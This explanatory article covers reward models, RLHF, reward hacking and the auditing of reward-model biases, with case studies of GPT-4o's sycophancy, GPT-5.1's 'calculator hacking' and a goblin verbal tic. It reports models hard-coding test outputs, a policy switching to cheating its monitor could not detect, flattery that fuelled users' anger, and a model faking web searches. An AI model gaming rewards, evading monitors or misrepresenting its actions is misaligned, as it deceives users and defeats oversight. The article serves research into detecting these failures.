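# Discovering Unanticipated Objectives in Reward Models from Changes in Behaviour

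## Reward models and the training they drive

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a model trained only on internet text mostly continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it to imitate example answers. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the scores are based on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

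The classic recipe is the one OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022. That recipe had roughly 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The reinforcement learning stage acts on little besides the reward model's score, so any property that raises the score can become more common in the model's answers, whether or not the developers wanted it.

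### Learning a score from comparisons

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer. Annotators therefore compare answers to the same prompt, either in pairs or in small rankings. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs is usually adapted from a language model by adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

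The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices. For a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose the higher-scoring answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.70 if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, the optimiser narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses their order. *AI Alignment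 From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 primer, still presents this loss as part of the standard pipeline.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward model's scale therefore has no natural zero, and a single score means little on its own. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

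The data also record which answer an annotator chose, but not why. One annotator may pick the longer answer because it covers more and another because it looks thorough, but the data record the same choice for both. The reward model learns to reward whatever features of the text predict the choice.

The reward signal is everything that sets the score in training, and a learned reward model is only one possible part of it. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers by a written criterion. Lambert reproduces a widely used judging prompt with an instruction not to let the length of the answers influence the judgment, which suggests that judges can't be trusted to ignore length on their own. In mathematics and programming, developers often rely on rules, such as a check of the final answer or a set of unit tests. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large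 Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all these signals share a weakness, because each reduces a complex human aim to a much simpler measure. For example, a judge's blind spots carry over into the reward, and a check of the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

### Training the policy

During reinforcement learning the language model under training is called the policy, and a frozen copy from before this stage serves as the reference model. The policy writes an answer, the reward signal scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's internal weights so that well-scored answers become more probable. Pushed hard enough, this process leads the policy towards odd answers unlike any that the annotators compared, and there the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Chen, Koyejo and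 Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, a paper on working out what a reward favours from a model's behaviour during training, write the resulting quantity as

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy at step $t$ and the reference model give to the answer. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The term in brackets is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 1.7; with $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 0.5. Averaged over the answers that the policy writes, the term in brackets equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,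 a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the penalty to each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

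$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A change in an answer's probability therefore gives information about the reward.

Real training only approaches this solution, in many small steps, and two algorithms for taking those steps are common in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses an additional learned network to estimate how much better an answer did than expected, adjusts the answer's probability accordingly, and clips the update to keep each step small. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use that network. Instead, the policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's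 score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt, so here too only differences between scores matter. During a training run, developers can save a series of copies of the policy, called checkpoints.

Current practice is more complicated than one reward model training one policy. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, many teams training models to reason have stopped using the KL penalty entirely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on problems with checkable answers and finished with a mixture of such problems and tasks scored by preference reward models. More recent recipes train separate specialists, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one final model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used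 more than ten specialists. Many reward signals shape such a model's behaviour, so analysing any one of them will explain only part of it.

### What is intended, rewarded and learned

An invented example shows how the designers' aim, the reward signal and the policy's behaviour can come apart. A company wants helpful answers. In its comparison data the fuller answers were usually also the longer ones, and the reward model picked up length together with helpfulness. Its score happens to equal the answer's true helpfulness plus 0.01 for every word, though nobody at the company knows this. A user asks how to reset a router, and the policy can give one of three replies:

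- a terse reply of 40 words, with a helpfulness of 2.0 and a score of 2.4;
- a complete reply of 120 words, with a helpfulness of 3.0 and a score of 4.2;
- a padded reply of 400 words that buries the steps in repetition, with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a score of 5.0.

The company would put the complete reply first and the padded one last. The reward model puts the padded reply first, and by the Bradley–Terry formula it predicts that 69 people in 100 would choose it over the complete one. What the policy learns depends on something else again. Let the reference model write the terse reply 60 per cent of the time, the complete one 39 per cent and the padded one 1 per cent. The exact solution above then gives these policies for different strengths of the penalty:

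| Policy | Terse | Complete | Padded | Average score | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 3.13 | 2.38 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 19% | 76% | 4% | 3.89 | 2.72 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 4% | 86% | 11% | 4.22 | 2.75 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | under 1% | 61% | 39% | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | under 1% | 1% | 99% | 4.99 | 1.03 |

The company's aim and the reward model are the same in every trained row. With β at 0.5, the policy has mostly learned to give complete answers, and a reviewer who read a handful would probably be satisfied, although padding already earns the highest score. With β at 0.1, the policy pads almost every time. The average score rises with each row down the table, so it does not show where helpfulness begins to fall.

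Reward hacking means gaining high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose, as the padded reply does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a single answer that scores above one threshold on the reward used in training (the proxy) and below another on a "gold" reward that measures the intended goal. With thresholds of 4.5 and 1.5, only the padded reply would count as a hack. Wang and colleagues instead define reward hacking for a whole policy, as a systematic shift of probability towards answers that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. The example also meets this definition when β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, since the average score rises by 0.29 while helpfulness drops by 0.52.

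A proxy that rules out such a trade is hard to find. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) repeats a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), they proved that this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is an exception, but no developer can count on having one. However, the theorem shows only that hacking is possible, and a given training run may never produce a policy that exploits the difference between the two rewards.

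Many training runs find ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an agent in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points and never finished the race, and language models that hard-coded the expected outputs of unit tests instead of writing working programs. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The held-out reward model could expose quirks peculiar to one half of the data, but not a preference for length that ran through both.

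Besides the penalty, there are several reasons why what a policy learns can differ from what the reward signal favours. The optimiser can reinforce only answers that the policy writes, so a high-scoring answer that never appears in training has no effect on the policy. The policy may also keep habits it had before training. If the reference model ended every answer with an offer of further help, the trained policy might well continue to do so even if the reward model didn't reward it. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to study checkpoints from throughout training, since it is hard to distinguish the biases a model already had from the behaviours that the reward reinforced by comparing fixed snapshots. A policy may also learn how its answers are scored. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tests for this in programming tasks, where one set of tests supplies the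 training reward and a separate gold set measures correctness. It measures how the model assesses the correctness of its own solution, whether it can predict what the training tests will accept, and whether it can identify a way to exploit the difference.

The router example stated the length bonus at the start. In practice, the company would see only the padded reply's total score of 5.0, without the breakdown into 1.0 for helpfulness and 4.0 for word count. It could test for a length bonus if it suspected one, and by now it probably would, since biases towards length and flattery are well known. Chen and colleagues are concerned with the properties that nobody suspects, the "unknown unknowns". An implicit objective is any describable property of answers that the reward signal favours, whether or not anyone intended it. If nobody had listed it before its discovery, it is an unforeseen objective.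 The problem is to work out which properties the reward signal favours, including unforeseen ones, from the scores and from how a model changes as it trains.

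## Auditing against a fixed list of traits

The most direct way to find out what a reward model favours is to list the properties it might favour and test for each one. Developers run these fixed-list audits to check for biases towards length or flattery, and public benchmarks apply the same idea to skills such as mathematics. These audits can measure a suspected trait precisely, but they don't test for traits that nobody has thought to list.

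### How an audit measures one trait

The auditor picks a trait, such as hedging, and collects prompts whose answers could show it. For each prompt the auditor writes a counterfactual pair, meaning two answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in that trait only. If the question is which city is the capital of Australia, one answer could be "The answer is Canberra" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". The reward model scores both answers, and the auditor averages the difference over all $n$ prompts:

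$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big].$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ is the answer with the trait and $y_i^{-}$ the answer without it. A positive average means that the reward model gives answers with the trait higher scores on average for these prompts. If the hedged answer scores 1.2 and the direct one 2.0, the difference is −0.8, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 31 people in 100 would choose the hedged answer.

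Hedging suits this method because the auditor can add a hedge without changing the rest of the answer. Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more explanation as well as more words, and a higher score could reflect either.

Average differences are also hard to compare between reward models, because each model has its own scale. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two reward models on the same benchmark. One scored the good answers 10.7 points above the bad ones on average and the other 2.8 points, although their accuracies were fairly close, at 85 and 80 per cent. Auditors therefore often report a win rate, the share of pairs in which the answer with the trait scores higher. But a win rate doesn't show how large the differences are. If a trait adds 0.1 to the score in nine pairs and subtracts 2.0 in the tenth, its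 win rate is 90 per cent but its average effect is −0.11. Training responds to the size of the differences, so an auditor should look at both figures.

A short list has a statistical advantage over an open-ended search. Suppose a trait shifts the score by a tenth of the standard deviation of the pair differences. An auditor who tests only that trait, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, needs about 790 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing 1,000 candidate traits at the same level should produce about 50 false alarms even if none of them affects the score. Dividing the significance level by 1,000, a standard correction, prevents nearly all of these, but each trait then needs about 2,400 pairs for the same chance of detection.

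### What an audit of five reward models found

Fein and colleagues audited three reward models from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. The Skywork and Allen Institute models were at or near the top of public rankings. The list began with three biases that earlier research had documented: length, overconfidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user).

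To test the effect of length, the researchers had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after it was lengthened.

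To test for overconfidence, the researchers added a hedge to correct answers and measured how much less often the reward model then preferred them to a plainly stated wrong answer. For sycophancy, they instead changed the prompt so that the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the model preferred that answer. They used only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.

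| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
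| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the Allen Institute's model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is long. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, and the curation seems to have overcorrected. All five models penalise hedging, even though a hedge is useful when the answer is wrong. On mathematics questions, the four newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge in fewer than 6 per cent of pairs.

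The audit also found two biases that, according to Fein and colleagues, nobody had described in reward models before. One concerns the position of the correct answer in a list of options. When the options appeared in running text, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The same model showed no gap on another set of questions. Position bias was already well known in language models that answer multiple-choice questions, so the audit extended the list with an idea from a neighbouring field.

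The other new bias concerns writing style. For 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how predictable each answer was to each of ten language models, relative to the others. An answer that is unusually predictable to one model resembles that model's own writing. This measure correlated only weakly with reward, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but the correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The researchers did not use counterfactual pairs in this test, so another property correlated with style could explain part of the effect.

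An auditor's pairs for a named trait can also help to correct that trait. Fein and colleagues used hedged and direct answers to find a direction in each reward model's internal states that separates them, then removed that direction. The average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The method did not work for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

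### Benchmarks as fixed lists

A reward-model benchmark is a larger list that anyone can run. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a set of prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Its successor, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe, has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

- factuality (475 prompts), which tests whether the reward model detects errors and invented facts;
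- precise instruction following (160), with instructions such as answering without the letter "u";
- mathematics (183);
- safety (450), which covers when to comply with a request related to harm and when to refuse it;
- focus (495), which tests whether the model can tell a good answer from one that is off the topic;
- ties (102), with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several equally good answers.

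In every domain except ties, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For ties, it should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with only small differences among the correct ones. About 70 per cent of the prompts come from real conversations with chat assistants and had not appeared in earlier tests.

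The benchmark is the strongest case for fixed lists, because scoring ready-made answers takes much less compute than training a policy, and everyone uses the same questions, so the results are repeatable and comparable between models. Malik and colleagues used it to evaluate more than 100 reward models. They also tested 113 of them with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt (here 16) and the reward model picks one. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

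The benchmark was less predictive of training results. In PPO experiments with 17 reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy, most clearly when they and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training results. The original benchmark, RewardBench, had a similar weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

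This kind of benchmark also gives little information about incidental traits. If a reward model gives a bonus to answers that end with an offer of further help, and all four answers to a question end that way, the bonus cancels out and accuracy stays the same.

### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

Suppose a reward model favours a harmful behaviour on only 1 prompt in 1,000, perhaps when the user mentions a particular medicine. An auditor draws 500 prompts at random from the same population. Each prompt has a probability of 0.999 of not triggering the behaviour, so the probability that none of them triggers it is

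$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

The audit therefore has a 61 per cent chance of containing no relevant prompt. Reducing this to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts. Even if one of the 500 prompts triggers the behaviour, the average can hide it, since a bonus of 3 points on that prompt would raise the average difference by only 0.006. Training uses far more prompts, and the 31,000 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would have included about 31 triggers at this rate.

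The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones in training and use. A collection of school mathematics problems will never include a question about medicines, however large it is. The choice of prompts matters even for traits on the list. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B was less accurate when correct mathematics solutions were long, but its scores tended to rise with length across the answers in RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.27). Longer answers may be better in that benchmark, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, an auditor who had run only one of the tests could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of prompt.

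### Traits that nobody lists

More prompts would not help detect a trait that nobody thought to measure. Chen and colleagues argue that people generally can't keep track of subtle shifts across thousands of answers, and so can't produce a complete list of traits by reading them. They compare open-ended discovery with lists of 3 and 15 objectives because a longer list covers more, but somebody still has to think of each entry. Even a known trait may get too little weight in testing, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025.

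Chen and colleagues call the missing traits "unknown unknowns", a term that had a somewhat different meaning in earlier machine-learning research. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used it for inputs that a classifier confidently gets wrong. In their example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

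Their method for finding such errors groups inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then asks a person for the true labels of a limited number of inputs, concentrating on groups that have already produced errors but still sampling the others. This works because the person can recognise a mislabelled dog immediately. An unforeseen objective in a reward model may not produce such an obvious error. A slightly more confident tone looks harmless in any one answer, and a reviewer might notice it only by comparing many answers from before and after training.

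A trait can be nominally on the list but hidden under a broad label. Chen and colleagues point out that an abstract objective such as "helpfulness" is difficult to interpret without examples of what it means in different contexts. In a hypothetical audit, an LLM judge rates helpfulness on 1,000 prompts before and after training. On 950 ordinary prompts, the average rating rises by 0.2 because the explanations have become clearer. On the other 50, which ask for help with something dangerous, it rises by 1.0 because the policy now complies. The overall rise is 0.24, most of which comes from the clearer explanations. Developers who saw only this overall rise could not tell that the policy had also become less safe.

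The opposite mistake is to treat a narrow test as if it covered every form of a trait. Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy as agreement with an answer that the user suggests, and they acknowledge that it takes other forms. An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The researchers gave eight language models posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Among 14,375 open-ended answers, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link between siding with the poster in the verdict and the length of the open-ended answer. An auditor who used only the verdicts would have missed the connection between sycophancy and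 length.

### When the list becomes a penalty

The exact solution for the ideal policy suggests that penalising a known bad trait during training can make an unknown one more common. Suppose that without a penalty a policy would answer honestly 20 per cent of the time, exploit a known flaw in the reward 70 per cent of the time and exploit an unknown flaw 10 per cent of the time. A penalty large enough to eliminate the known exploit leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Honest answers rise to 67 per cent, but the unknown exploit also rises from 10 to 33 per cent, although its reward has not changed.

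Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this kind of shift in an arithmetic puzzle task. The policy had to return a program containing a solution, along with a function for testing that solution. It received full reward if the solution passed the policy's own test, so it could cheat in several ways. A monitor could detect only one of these, replacing the test with one that always passes. Without a penalty, the policy cheated in this way most of the time. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped replacing the test, but in about 26 per cent of attempts it now removed a check on the puzzle's rules, which the monitor could not detect. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer cheated.

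Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. However, they chose the tasks and monitors so that penalties would have this effect. The experiments show that penalising listed behaviours can redirect a policy towards unlisted ones, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary training runs.

In a more typical setup, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models above, and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a measure of sycophancy did not change. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale up to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Someone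 who audited only length, sycophancy and multiple-choice knowledge would have concluded that the correction had worked. In hindsight, the shift makes sense because hedges take up words and the reward model already scored hedged answers lower.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test answers cannot, in general, reveal this kind of failure. Any score computed on such a set can be identical whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another trait or made the answers worse, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every test answer. This is because the trained policy depends on the reference model as well as on the reward. Suppose a corrected reward model scores an overconfident answer at 4 and a careful one at 3, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of the overconfident answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The trained policy gives that answer about 0.5 per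 cent of the time if the reference model gives it 1 time in 10,000, but 86 per cent of the time if the reference model gives it 1 time in 10. The reward model is the same in both cases, so every score on the fixed test set is the same too.

A published method for correcting length bias illustrates the problem. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But the policy's alternatives compete within individual prompts, and there all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

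Their remedy is to optimise a policy against the reward model before and after a correction and compare the answers. The comparison covers at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, as well as overall quality. They prove that it can distinguish the possible outcomes if the auditor tracks every irrelevant trait that might change. In practice the auditor tracks a chosen set of traits, so a clean result rules out a shift only in those traits.

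## Unforeseen objectives found in deployed models

OpenAI has published accounts of three unwanted changes that its usual checks missed and that reached ChatGPT's users: excessive agreement, misuse of a web browser and overuse of the word "goblin". The cases differ in how predictable the behaviour was and how strongly OpenAI's evidence links it to a reward.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

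Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (in which some users receive the new version and others the old one) seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions.

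After two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

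Some invented numbers show how this could happen without a fault in the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 1.5. If the ratings carry 20 per cent of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.95. The order reverses at 37.5 per cent, which a developer could not predict by examining either signal alone.

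OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. It reported no training run that removed only the ratings reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter statement earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

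None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. But staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, so it was not strictly an unforeseen objective.

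The A/B test could not easily make up for this gap because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating used in the new reward. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a more sycophantic model will score better on both the reward and that measure. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

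### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

The reasoning version of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models and reports that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour.

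Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have found the behaviour before users met it. They take a random sample of user messages from real conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, delete everything after each sampled message and have the new, unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit then searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. When the audit finds one, the researchers write a grading instruction for it, and an LLM judge estimates how often the misbehaviour occurs. After the release, they apply the same instruction to real traffic to check the estimate.

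In a retrospective test, Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these models. They regard the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on a single, relatively common behaviour.

Replaying conversations avoids some of the limits of fixed prompts, partly because it covers many more prompts. In real use of GPT-5.4, a later model, calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, a random sample of 500 prompts would have an 84 per cent chance of containing no cases, whereas 200,000 conversations would contain about 70. The prompts also come from real users, so nobody has to guess which questions might trigger the behaviour.

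Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional test sets, the figure was 99 to 100 per cent.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays' estimates across all 20 categories were no better on the main statistical test than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

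The largest error was for calculator hacking itself. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was about 21 times that. At the predicted rate, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain only three or four cases, which an audit could easily miss. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real product. They suspect the main cause was a separate system for generating answers, which they have since changed. A behaviour that depends on a tool may be particularly sensitive to such differences.

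Audits can also miss rare behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated how common a new behaviour would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 real conversations to find it almost certainly, assuming that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. The threshold was about 2.9 cases per 100,000 conversations, or 20 expected cases in the sample, since the chance of then seeing fewer than ten is only about 0.5 per cent. The audit found nothing new. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption about detection, because a subtle change of style could appear thousands of times without being recognised as misbehaviour.

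Calculator hacking has been detected, but its link to a reward is much less clear. Williams and colleagues classify it as a form of reward hacking, but their paper does not identify the reward that encouraged it. Descriptions of the behaviour also suggest different motives. Their definition emphasises pretending to have searched, which a reward for searching could explain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which a penalty for poor citations could explain. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring otherwise similar answers with and without the fake search, and with and without citations.

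OpenAI's earlier checks had no category for calculator hacking. Their difficult prompts came from conversations in which previous models had misbehaved, so they were better suited to measuring known problems than to finding new ones. Open-ended discovery found calculator hacking and requests for unnecessary confirmation, and by March 2026 OpenAI had added both to the list of deceptive behaviours whose frequency it estimates before a release.

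Outside auditors can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. Their estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. However, when the LLM judge looks for misalignment, it normally reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Withholding that reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

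### Goblins and gremlins

The goblin case comes closest to a pure unforeseen objective. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single metaphor like this could be charming, and no evaluation score or training measurement pointed to a problem.

Users first complained, after the release of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. The words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated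 again after users and employees noticed.

The second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

This pattern alone did not show that a reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, and the model might have mentioned goblins simply to follow those instructions. OpenAI therefore examined answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality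 stood out immediately. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

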